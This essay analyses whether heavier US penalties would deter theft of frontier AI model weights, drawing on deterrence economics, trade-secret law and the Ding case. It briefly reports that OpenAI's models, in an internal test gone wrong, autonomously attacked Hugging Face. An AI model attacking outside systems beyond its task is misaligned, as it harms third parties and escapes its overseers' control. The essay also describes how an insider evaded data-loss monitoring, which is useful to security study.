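# Would Stronger Legal Remedies Deter Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights?

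## Weight theft, the likely thieves and the laws that apply

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude computes its answers using billions or trillions of these numbers, which hold nearly everything the developer paid to teach it. The weights are stored as files, so anyone who copies them and has the right software and hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

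Stealing the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, is already a serious federal crime in the United States. Whether a heavier penalty would deter a thief depends on what the thief wants, what they can do with the weights, and whether the United States could bring them to court.

### What a copy is worth

Training is the main expense in building a frontier model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief gets the trained model without the money, training data,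 chips and researchers that an honest rival would need to develop one.

To use stolen weights, according to RAND, a thief needs computing power for inference (the work of producing answers) and the model's architecture, the blueprint for how the numbers fit together. The architecture takes little information to describe, many employees know it, and an expert may be able to infer it from the weights. Computing power is harder for a small thief to get. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes 25 of them. A cloud company would have no trouble supplying that many, but they are out of reach for most engineers at home. Serving millions of customers takes far more. Someone also has to adapt the software that spreads the model across the chips, but plenty of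 engineers outside the leading laboratories can do this, because they already do it with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

A stolen copy also loses its advantage over time. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so within a year or so the thief may hold something close to what anyone can download free. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the possible loss higher, at years of technological advantage. That is hard to reconcile with the measured gap unless the thief uses the stolen model to speed up its own research, which it might. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, and a good technique can stay useful after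 the model is outdated. Other uses don't require a model better than what is freely available. Whoever holds the files can remove the model's safeguards and run it unmonitored, and no one can recall the copies.

In distillation, a developer sends a great many questions to somebody else's model and trains its own model on the answers. Unlike weight theft, this copies the other model's abilities, imperfectly, without taking its weights. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that three Chinese laboratories had run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, were accusing six China-based firms of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of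 Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Politicians tend to call distillation theft, and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April 2026, is a response to it. Sokhansanj argues persuasively that the label is legally wrong, because a trade secret has to be secret and any account holder can read a model's ordinary answers. That argument doesn't cover weights kept on a locked server. But distillation gives an offshore company a legally safer way to get some of what it would gain from stolen weights, and any estimate of how tempting weight theft is has to allow for that.

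### Three kinds of thief

An insider is an employee, a contractor or a supplier's worker who steals using access that came with the job. The motive may be money, a better job elsewhere, a start-up, a grievance or loyalty to another country. Insiders rarely have the chips to profit from a frontier model on their own, so most need a buyer or a new employer. They are also the easiest thieves to arrest, since they usually live and work near the victim, but they are much harder to prosecute if they leave the country first. In autumn 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The charge concerns confidential conversations, not weights. The court kept the engineer in custody after prosecutors argued that the accused had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording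 Case*), and a judge has set the trial for 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

An offshore competitor is a company outside the victim's country that steals weights or knowingly uses stolen ones. Unlike the insider, it has chips, engineers and customers, so it can use a copy to earn revenue or to develop its next model faster. Managers who stay at home may never face an American court, but American penalties could still hurt a company that sells in the United States, raises money there or buys American chips.

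A state service is a government intelligence or military agency, or a contractor hacking on its orders. It is more likely to use stolen weights for cyber operations and military or scientific work than to sell access to them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, treat foreign theft of weights as one of three national-security emergencies that the US government should plan for, and warn that it could badly weaken the government's ability to respond to a dangerous model. State services have more resources than any other thief. Their officers work in their own country, protected by the government that ordered the theft, and a fine means little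 to them.

These thieves overlap. A state service can recruit an insider, and a competitor can receive what the state service takes. Criminal gangs could steal weights too, but for now "LLMJacking" is easier. In this crime, a gang hijacks a company's paid access to a model and resells it. The victim pays for the chips that run the model, whereas a gang with stolen weights would have to find its own. Investigators at Google saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

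### What the law already threatens

American law protects weights mainly as trade secrets. Villasenor's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (2025), quotes the federal definition, which covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Private weights fit this definition. Nobody can read a large model's weights and say what they mean, but Villasenor argues that a company can own a trade secret it doesn't understand, and the owner of weights can at least identify the exact file. Weights left on an unprotected server might fail the "reasonable measures" test, and published weights don't qualify because they are no longer secret.

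Four provisions are the most relevant to weight theft. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners a federal civil suit, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking.

| Provision | What the prosecutor or owner must prove | Maximum for a person | Maximum for an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1831 | Knowing theft, copying or receipt of a trade secret, while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | $10 million, or three times the secret's value to the organisation if that is more |
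| Economic Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1832 | Knowing theft, copying or receipt of a trade secret tied to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, while intending or knowing that this will injure the owner | 10 years and a $250,000 fine | $5 million, or three times the secret's value to the organisation if that is more |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1836 | Misappropriation: acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means, or while knowing of its improper origin | No prison. An injunction and damages, plus up to twice the damages again for wilful and malicious conduct | The same |
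| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access to a computer without authorisation, or in excess of it, that obtains information | 1 year; 5 years if the motive is gain or the information is worth over $5,000; 10 for a repeat offender | A $500,000 fine for a felony |

A general sentencing rule lets a judge set a criminal fine at up to twice the offender's gain or the victim's loss, if that exceeds the maximum that would otherwise apply. For organisations, the maximum fines under §§ 1831 and 1832 already rise with the value of what was stolen, up to three times that value. The value includes the research costs that the thief avoided, so the maximum fine for stealing a model that cost $200 million to train would be about $600 million.

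Which of the two Economic Espionage Act crimes applies depends on who benefits from the theft. An engineer who takes weights to a private start-up abroad commits the § 1832 offence. Prosecutors must tie the theft to a foreign government to get the longer sentence under § 1831. They can bring both charges together, as they did against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, though his case concerned documents about AI chips and software, not weights.

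In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), as Sokhansanj explains, the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a rule about which parts of a system a person may enter, generally regardless of their purpose. An outside hacker who breaks in to copy weights plainly violates the Act, but an engineer whose job includes access to the weights probably doesn't violate it by copying them for a rival. The case against that engineer therefore rests on trade-secret law.

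The US government can use some legal tools without having a defendant in custody. Export controls can make it a crime to send certain technology abroad without a licence, and the Commerce Department's Entity List cuts named foreign parties off from controlled American goods. Blocking sanctions freeze a foreign party's property within US jurisdiction.

### How much theft is publicly known

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND had reported at least one known case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model was permanently leaked. The two statements are compatible because in both of RAND's examples, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders before somebody passed them on. Whether these leaks count as theft or as broken promises depends partly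 on how one defines theft.

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was located online, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group could put questions to the model without authorisation, but the report describes no copy of the weights. A developer can shut off access once it finds the account, but it can't shut off a copy.

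The breaches at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses, come closer to a confirmed case. In October 2026 a criminal group stole internal credentials. Later that month intruders broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and reached customer data from there. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the company's notice of 9 November listed a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data accessed. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also counts weights among the affected data, while Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". None of the three reports identifies the models. Fireworks' business includes serving open-weight models, so these may well have been customised versions of public models, and the attackers seem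 to have been after access tokens. As of December 2026, "no confirmed case" therefore needs qualifying. Outsiders have accessed some model weights, but nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier developer's finished model.

It is tempting to credit the law for that. A rough identity shows why the credit would be premature:

known cases = attempts × chance of success × chance the victim notices × chance the public hears

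As a hypothetical example, suppose thieves make ten attempts a year and a fifth succeed. If victims notice 30% of the successful thefts and the public hears of 30% of those, two thefts a year would produce only 0.18 publicly known cases a year, or one every five or six years. Fear of punishment affects the number of attempts, but a few years without a known case could also result from attempts failing, victims not noticing thefts, or the public not hearing of them.

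Those other terms are probably low. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Wasil and colleagues saw critical gaps in the government's ability to detect AI threats and proposed regular interviews with laboratory staff to fill them. The public can also learn of a breach without learning who was behind it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, according to commentary in Lawfare, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal test that went wrong, but a spy agency would not have come forward.

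Attempts could also be few for reasons unrelated to the law. Terabytes are hard to smuggle out, and distillation and free open-weight models satisfy some of the demand. Researchers also can't compare attempts before and after an increase in penalties, because Congress last raised the § 1831 fines in 2013 and the § 1832 fine for organisations in 2016, years before today's frontier models existed.

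### Punishment and denial

Around 1960 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter an attack that also apply to theft. Deterrence by punishment makes the expected penalty exceed the expected gain, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed or too difficult to attempt. Prison terms, damages and sanctions deter mostly by punishment, and locked-down servers and tight limits on who can copy a file deter by denial. Some legal remedies do a little of both, since an order that stops a competitor from selling a product built on stolen weights also reduces the value of the theft.

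The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, both as the thief perceives them. Longer sentences and larger fines increase the size but leave the chance roughly unchanged. For an insider, their effect depends on whether the prospect of twenty years would deter someone whom ten or fifteen would not. An offshore competitor may never pay a judgment, so the effect depends on how much of its business is within reach of American law. A state intelligence service may not consider court-imposed penalties at all.

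## Working out the penalty a thief expects

The standard economic model of this calculation comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker treats crime as an ordinary choice. People offend when they expect to gain more from the crime than from putting the same time and resources into something else. They needn't calculate perfectly, and they needn't have unusual motives, because they differ from other people in their costs and benefits.

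Let Y be the thief's gain, p the chance of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money. U stands for how much the thief values a given sum. Then:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A convicted thief ends up with the gain minus the punishment, and any other thief keeps the whole gain. Some people dislike gambles and others enjoy them. For someone in between, who regards a 5% chance of losing $1 million as exactly as bad as losing $50,000 for certain, the formula reduces to a comparison of two sums. Theft pays if:

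Y > p × f

Y should include only what the thief gains beyond the honest alternative. A fine is already in money. To convert a prison sentence into money, Becker adds the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they place on lost freedom and consumption, discounting later years. The same sentence is therefore a larger penalty for a well-paid AI engineer than for someone with poor job prospects.

### The chance of punishment

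Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review chapter by an American criminologist, points out that the chance of punishment is really a chain of chances, one for each stage of the criminal justice system. For weight theft the chain might look like this:

chance of punishment = detection × attribution × capture × conviction

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. Suppose the owner notices a quarter of thefts, investigators identify the thief in half of those, police arrest half of the thieves identified, and prosecutors convict 80% of those arrested. The overall chance of conviction is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 5%.

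Improving some steps would raise the chance of punishment more than improving others. If prosecutors never lost a case, the overall chance would rise only from 5% to 6.25%, but if owners noticed every theft, it would rise to 20%. A very low probability at any one step also makes punishment unlikely overall. A hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service and never travels abroad might face a 1% chance of arrest after identification, which would reduce the overall chance to 0.1% if the other numbers stayed the same.

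The prison sentence belongs in f, measured as the time a thief would actually serve. The ten- and fifteen-year terms in the Economic Espionage Act are maximums. If judges usually impose four years, raising the maximum changes the thief's calculation only if judges then impose longer sentences.

### Four years against eight

Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $2 million for a set of weights. The engineer expects four years in prison if convicted, counts each year as a $500,000 loss, and puts the chance of conviction at 5%. The expected penalty is 5% of the $2 million prison loss, or $100,000, which is a twentieth of the gain. Doubling either the chance of conviction or the sentence raises the expected penalty to $200,000.

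That treats a year in prison in the distant future as just as bad as one that starts tomorrow, but most people mind the distant year less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss of $500,000 one year from now is equivalent to losing about $455,000 today, and the same loss eight years from now is equivalent to losing about $233,000 today. Four years in prison are then equivalent to 3.17 times the annual loss and eight years to 5.33 times, so doubling the sentence makes the penalty only about 1.7 times as large.

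| Case | Chance | Punishment in today's money | Expected penalty | Chance at which theft stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years, no discounting | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | 100% |
| Chance doubled | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | 100% |
| Sentence doubled | 5% | $4 million | $200,000 | 50% |
| Four years, discounted at 10% | 5% | $1.58 million | $79,000 | None |
| Chance doubled | 10% | $1.58 million | $158,000 | None |
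| Sentence doubled | 5% | $2.67 million | $133,000 | 75% |

The last column divides the $2 million gain by the cost of the punishment. "None" means that the gain would exceed that cost even if conviction were certain. At this discount rate, even an endless sentence would be equivalent to a loss of only $5 million, so at a 5% chance of punishment the expected penalty could not exceed $250,000. No prison term would deter this engineer unless the chance of punishment rose to at least 40%.

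But the engineer has other things to lose. If the authorities recover the $2 million, the break-even chance in the undiscounted four-year case falls from 100% to 50%. If conviction also ends a career worth another $3 million, it falls to about 29%, which is still almost six times the assumed chance.

With discounting, moving from a four-year sentence to an eight-year one raises the expected penalty from $79,000 to $133,000. The longer sentence changes the decision only for people who expect to gain an amount between those two figures. Those who expect less were already better off not stealing, and those who expect more will still steal. Given what a frontier model costs to train, bribes could easily be far above that range.

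### The case for severity

Tougher sentences are attractive because they look cheap. Hiring investigators costs money immediately, while Congress can double a maximum sentence now and pay for the extra prison years later. Becker reasoned that if offenders cared only about the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment (p × f), the cheapest policy would be to make the punishment enormous and let the chance of conviction fall close to zero. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals so harshly but caught so few of them.

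In Becker's model, people who enjoy risk are deterred more by a higher chance of conviction than by a heavier punishment, and the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. Judges in Becker's day generally believed that the chance of conviction mattered more, and early statistical work on seven American felonies mostly agreed, which in the model implies that criminals liked risk. A salaried engineer with a mortgage may well be more cautious than a burglar, so heavier punishment could work better on people who steal model weights than on street criminals.

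Another explanation for the same pattern doesn't depend on a taste for risk. Nagin argues that disgrace among friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing may hurt far more than the formal sentence, and that an arrest can cause both whatever the sentence. If arrest alone ended a career worth $3 million, the 6.25% chance of arrest in the example above would add about $188,000 to the expected penalty, more than the prison term adds. A higher chance of arrest would increase that amount, but a longer sentence would not.

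### Evidence from other crimes

Nobody has measured how weight thieves respond to penalties, so the evidence has to come from other crimes. The main reviews of that evidence broadly agree. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013) found consistent evidence that more police presence deters crime, but at most a modest effect from lengthening sentences that are already long. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), which reviews the economics literature, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legitimate jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

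These reviews don't show that every step between a crime and its punishment matters equally. The studies behind them mostly concern police, and Nagin now concludes more narrowly that the chance of *apprehension* deters more than the severity of the punishment. Police presence also makes a crime harder to carry out, so part of the measured effect may be closer to denial than to punishment.

The deterrent effect of severe penalties is hard to measure. Places with more crime may pass tougher laws, which can make those laws look useless or even harmful. Longer sentences also prevent some crimes by keeping offenders locked up rather than by deterring anyone. (Locking up insiders would prevent little further theft of weights, since an engineer loses access when fired.) The most informative studies therefore compare similar people who faced different sentences partly by luck.

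The economists Helland and Tabarrok studied whether California's three-strikes law deterred crime. Under that law, people with two earlier convictions for certain serious or violent felonies, known as strikes, could face 25 years or more in prison for a third conviction. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had one strike and had been tried for a second, but were convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison. Nagin reports that arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes. The threat did deter some crime, but it took the prospect of decades in prison, and the cost of that imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

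Other increases in severity had less effect. Nagin describes a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that moved gun offenders with felony records into federal court, where they faced much longer sentences. Raphael and Ludwig compared adults with juveniles in Richmond, and Richmond with cities that had followed similar trends, and found no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at age 18, when adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. The drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

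The best evidence on the other side comes from Italy. In July 2006 its parliament cut up to three years from most prisoners' sentences to relieve overcrowding, and almost 22,000 people left prison on 1 August. Anyone who committed another crime within five years and received a new sentence of more than two years would also have to serve the time that the pardon had cancelled. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face very different amounts of extra prison time for reoffending, depending on when they had entered prison.

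Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, followed 20,950 of these former prisoners for seven months, during which 11.5% returned to prison on a new charge. Each extra month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points. Among people with the same original sentence, 12.9% of those with below-median suspended time returned, compared with 10.2% of those with above-median time. Drago and colleagues estimated that raising the expected sentence by 50% would cut reoffending by about 35% over the seven months. This large effect contradicts any simple claim that severity doesn't matter.

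Among people with the same original sentence, those with more suspended time had necessarily spent less time in prison. They may have reoffended less because Italy's crowded prisons had done them less damage, as Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out in its review of the evidence. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of time served from the effect of suspended time, and the 35% figure assumes that time served makes no difference to reoffending.

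Even if fear explains the whole result, a longer maximum sentence for weight theft may not have the same effect. The former prisoners had all experienced prison, and each faced a definite number of extra months. An engineer without a criminal record who reads about a new statutory maximum faces a much less definite penalty. The effect was also very small, and statistically uncertain, among former prisoners whose original sentences had exceeded 69 months.

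In Nagin's view, the first months of prison deter a good deal, and each further year adds less. In a randomised trial he reviews, the imminent threat of even a short stay in jail was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue fines. American law already allows sentences of ten or fifteen years for stealing weights, so raising them further would probably add little deterrence. It would add more if judges now impose short sentences and a reform made them substantially longer.

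Durlauf and Nagin suggest, based on the same research, that a government could probably reduce crime without spending more by shortening sentences and moving the savings into policing, though they call this conclusion tentative.

### Planned theft and corporate crime

Most of this research concerns drugs, guns, property crime and teenagers. Stealing a frontier model takes planning, so the thief has time to think about consequences. Someone who plans carefully may also be more patient. At a discount rate of 3%, eight years in prison weigh about 1.9 times as much as four, compared with 1.7 times at a higher rate. Greater patience and caution about risk give some reason to expect longer sentences to deter engineers more than they did the young men in Florida.

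But an engineer also has more to lose from arrest alone, which is a reason to think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. The potential gain is also much larger than in most street crime, so a penalty that discourages a car thief may be trivial compared with the price of a frontier model. The finding that certainty matters more probably applies to insiders, though with less confidence than the volume of research on street crime might suggest, and the size of the effects found in that research does not apply to them.

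There is some closer evidence for companies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. The review covers offences that companies, or employees acting for them, commit to achieve the company's goals. That includes a competitor that steals weights to improve its product, but not an insider who sells them for personal gain.

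Punitive sanctions had no consistent effect. Across ten studies that compared companies at one point in time, the average correlation between punishment and compliance was about 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18), which is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. Combinations of different kinds of legal action had slightly higher correlations with compliance, which were small but statistically significant at about 0.1 for both companies and individuals. Of the 25 average effects that Simpson and colleagues calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

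The data are weak because most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies, and the less rigorous studies tended to report more deterrence. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a shorter journal version, used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single strategies, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, though that result varied with the type of study. Regulators can't inspect a laboratory in another country as they can a domestic factory, so an offshore competitor is probably harder to deter than the companies in these studies.

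### What thieves believe about the risk

The penalty a thief expects depends on how likely the thief thinks it is to be imposed. In the engineer's case, the true chance of 5% gives an expected penalty of $100,000 without discounting. An engineer who believes the chance is 1% expects a penalty of $20,000, and one who believes it is 20% expects $400,000. If a company secretly installs better monitoring, it will catch more thieves, but the monitoring won't deter anyone until people hear about it.

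Beliefs about severity may be even less accurate. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers by the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. An AI engineer surely knows that selling the company's weights is illegal, but may not know whether the maximum sentence is ten years or fifteen. A foreign company can ask its lawyers, and an intelligence service can look at what happened to its officers after past operations.

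Tyler (2024) discusses how people perceive risk, and ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. At a 10% discount rate, a three-year wait between theft and prison would make the sentence count for a quarter less to the thief. Nagin is less sure that speed matters, because some people would rather serve a prison term soon than wait for it.

People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of Chalfin and McCrary's review, reports the argument that small changes in a very low perceived risk can therefore have large effects. If so, one well-publicised arrest for weight theft might deter theft more than the change in the true odds of arrest would justify. But in another study that Nagin reviews, Hjalmarsson found no convincing change in young American men's self-reported offending when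 they legally became adults, even though they raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points.

### Penalties that courts can't collect

A fine or a damages award deters only up to the amount that the court can actually take. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell was writing mainly about accidents, where someone with few assets has too little reason to be careful because they could never pay for the harm, but the logic also applies to theft:

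effective penalty = the smaller of the penalty imposed and the assets within reach

Suppose an offshore competitor faces a 20% chance of a $600 million fine for stealing a model, but American courts can seize only $30 million of its assets. Its expected penalty is 20% of $30 million, or $6 million, rather than the $120 million it would be if courts could collect the whole fine. Doubling the fine to $1.2 billion would not change that. The expected penalty would rise to $12 million if courts found another $30 million of the company's property to seize. A bigger fine would still raise the expected penalty for a competitor with large American sales.

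Insiders run out of money sooner. If Congress raised the maximum fine above $250,000, an engineer with $400,000 in savings would have at most another $150,000 to lose. Prison partly solves this problem because it can punish someone who has no money, but it requires an arrest. A company can't be imprisoned, and its managers can often avoid prison by staying in their home country.

### Leaving a reason to stop

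Making every penalty as heavy as possible also gives someone who has already committed a lesser crime less reason not to commit a worse one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) developed the idea of marginal deterrence, which holds that punishments should rise with the harm to preserve that reason.

An engineer who has copied a model's weights can delete them, take them to a start-up, sell them to a foreign government or publish them. Current law sets a longer maximum sentence when the theft benefits a foreign government. Suppose the engineer expects four years for taking the weights to the start-up and eight for selling them to the foreign government, with the same 5% chance of conviction and 10% discount rate as before. The foreign sale then adds about $54,000 to the expected penalty. If Congress raised the shorter sentence to eight years as well, that difference would disappear,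 and the foreign buyer would no longer have to outbid the start-up to offset it.

The same problem could arise with distillation. If the law punishes distillation as severely as stealing the weights, a competitor that can already learn a good deal from a model's answers has less reason to stop there. Punishing a thief less for returning or destroying a copy before anyone else receives it would give the thief a reason to stop even after the theft.

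## Deterring insiders

Insiders are easier to punish than other weight thieves because they usually live near the victim and leave a trail in its access logs. An AI engineer who is caught may also lose their career, company shares, and right to live in the United States. The main weakness in deterring insiders is detection, because copying files for a buyer can look much like ordinary work.

The best-documented example is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. An FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding took documents about the chips, networking and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights, but an engineer who wanted to steal weights might have similar ambitions and contacts.

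### How Google found out

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to The Wire China, a recruiter later put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. He uploaded his first batch of files the same month.

He copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Pasting removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software used to flag confidential material. The government says he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, by spring 2023 (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*).

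Google's software logged about six million uploads and downloads a day, and for a year and a half nobody noticed Ding's. In early December 2023, a Google investigator questioned him about 66 files. Ding, who was in China at the time, denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. Meanwhile, an intern in California was swiping Ding's badge to make him seem to be at work, and nobody at Google noticed that the internet address of Ding's laptop was in China.

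Later that month somebody outside Google told the company about a talk that Ding had given in Beijing. He had been advertising his own start-up, Zhisuan, and had promised on a slide to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. Google suspended his network access within an hour, and investigators then used its logs to find out what he had uploaded. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

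The logs were good evidence once somebody had a reason to read them, but they hadn't triggered an alert in time. If Ding had skipped the public talk or booked a flight a few days earlier, he might now be out of reach of US authorities. He was worried enough to tell a colleague during his fundraising trip that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time, yet he was back in California by late December. He must have thought the risk was tolerable, and he had been getting away with it for nineteen months.

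Weights would be harder to take this way because terabytes of data can't be pasted into a notes app and a laboratory can limit access to a small group. By contrast, Ding's lawyers claimed that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). But some engineers move weights between servers as part of their work, and one of them could try to hide an extra copy among the legitimate ones.

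### The espionage acquittal

The jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. Each of the seven categories of secrets carried one count of trade-secret theft under § 1832 and one of economic espionage under § 1831. The defence had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. That argument failed on the theft counts because the crime does not require finding a buyer. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as reported in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

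The espionage counts also required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Before the trial, Chhabria rejected the argument that the counts required a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But on 20 August 2026 he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts, mainly because of the timing.

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding stole the files by uploading them between May 2022 and April 2023. Their evidence of his interest in the Chinese state came from the last four months of 2023, when he courted state-owned companies and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. The judge wrote that even then Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). None of his colleagues in China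 appeared to be affiliated with the government.

The prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the same files to his own computer in December 2023, after making those contacts. Chhabria doubted that they had ever presented the download to the jury as a theft. His ruling called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he intended to help a foreign state.

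A longer maximum sentence under § 1831 would have made no difference in this case. Prosecutors might have won on the heavier charge if they had presented the December download as a separate theft. Congress could also make such cases easier to prove by extending the offence to anyone who decides to benefit a foreign government while still holding stolen files. Both changes would make conviction more likely without increasing the punishment.

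### A year less a day

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Each of the seven theft counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

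Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors couldn't show he intended to cause a loss. Federal sentencing guidelines tie the recommended term for theft largely to the size of the loss, so on that view the range was zero to six months. The lawyers also cited the judge's finding that Ding never built a product with the documents and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground.

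A judge would probably find a much larger loss than in Ding's case if an engineer sold a working copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A weight thief who expected Ding's sentence would therefore probably be underestimating the punishment. But other AI engineers are more likely to have heard of Ding's sentence than to know how the sentencing guidelines treat loss.

Ding's sentence is one day short of a year, which may also affect whether he is deported. US immigration law generally treats theft as an aggravated felony if the sentence is at least one year, and that makes it much easier to deport a permanent resident. Ding could still lose his green card. Deportation might be a heavier penalty than prison for an engineer who wants to stay in California, but it would have been a much weaker threat to Ding, who was already planning to move to China.

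More than four years passed between the first upload and the sentence. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, that delay reduces the punishment's weight at the time of the theft by about a third. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing his conviction as of 19 October and that the State Department had sanctioned his business network. Prosecutors can also appeal this kind of acquittal, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains, but they would have to show that a reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence.

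### Sentences in other cases

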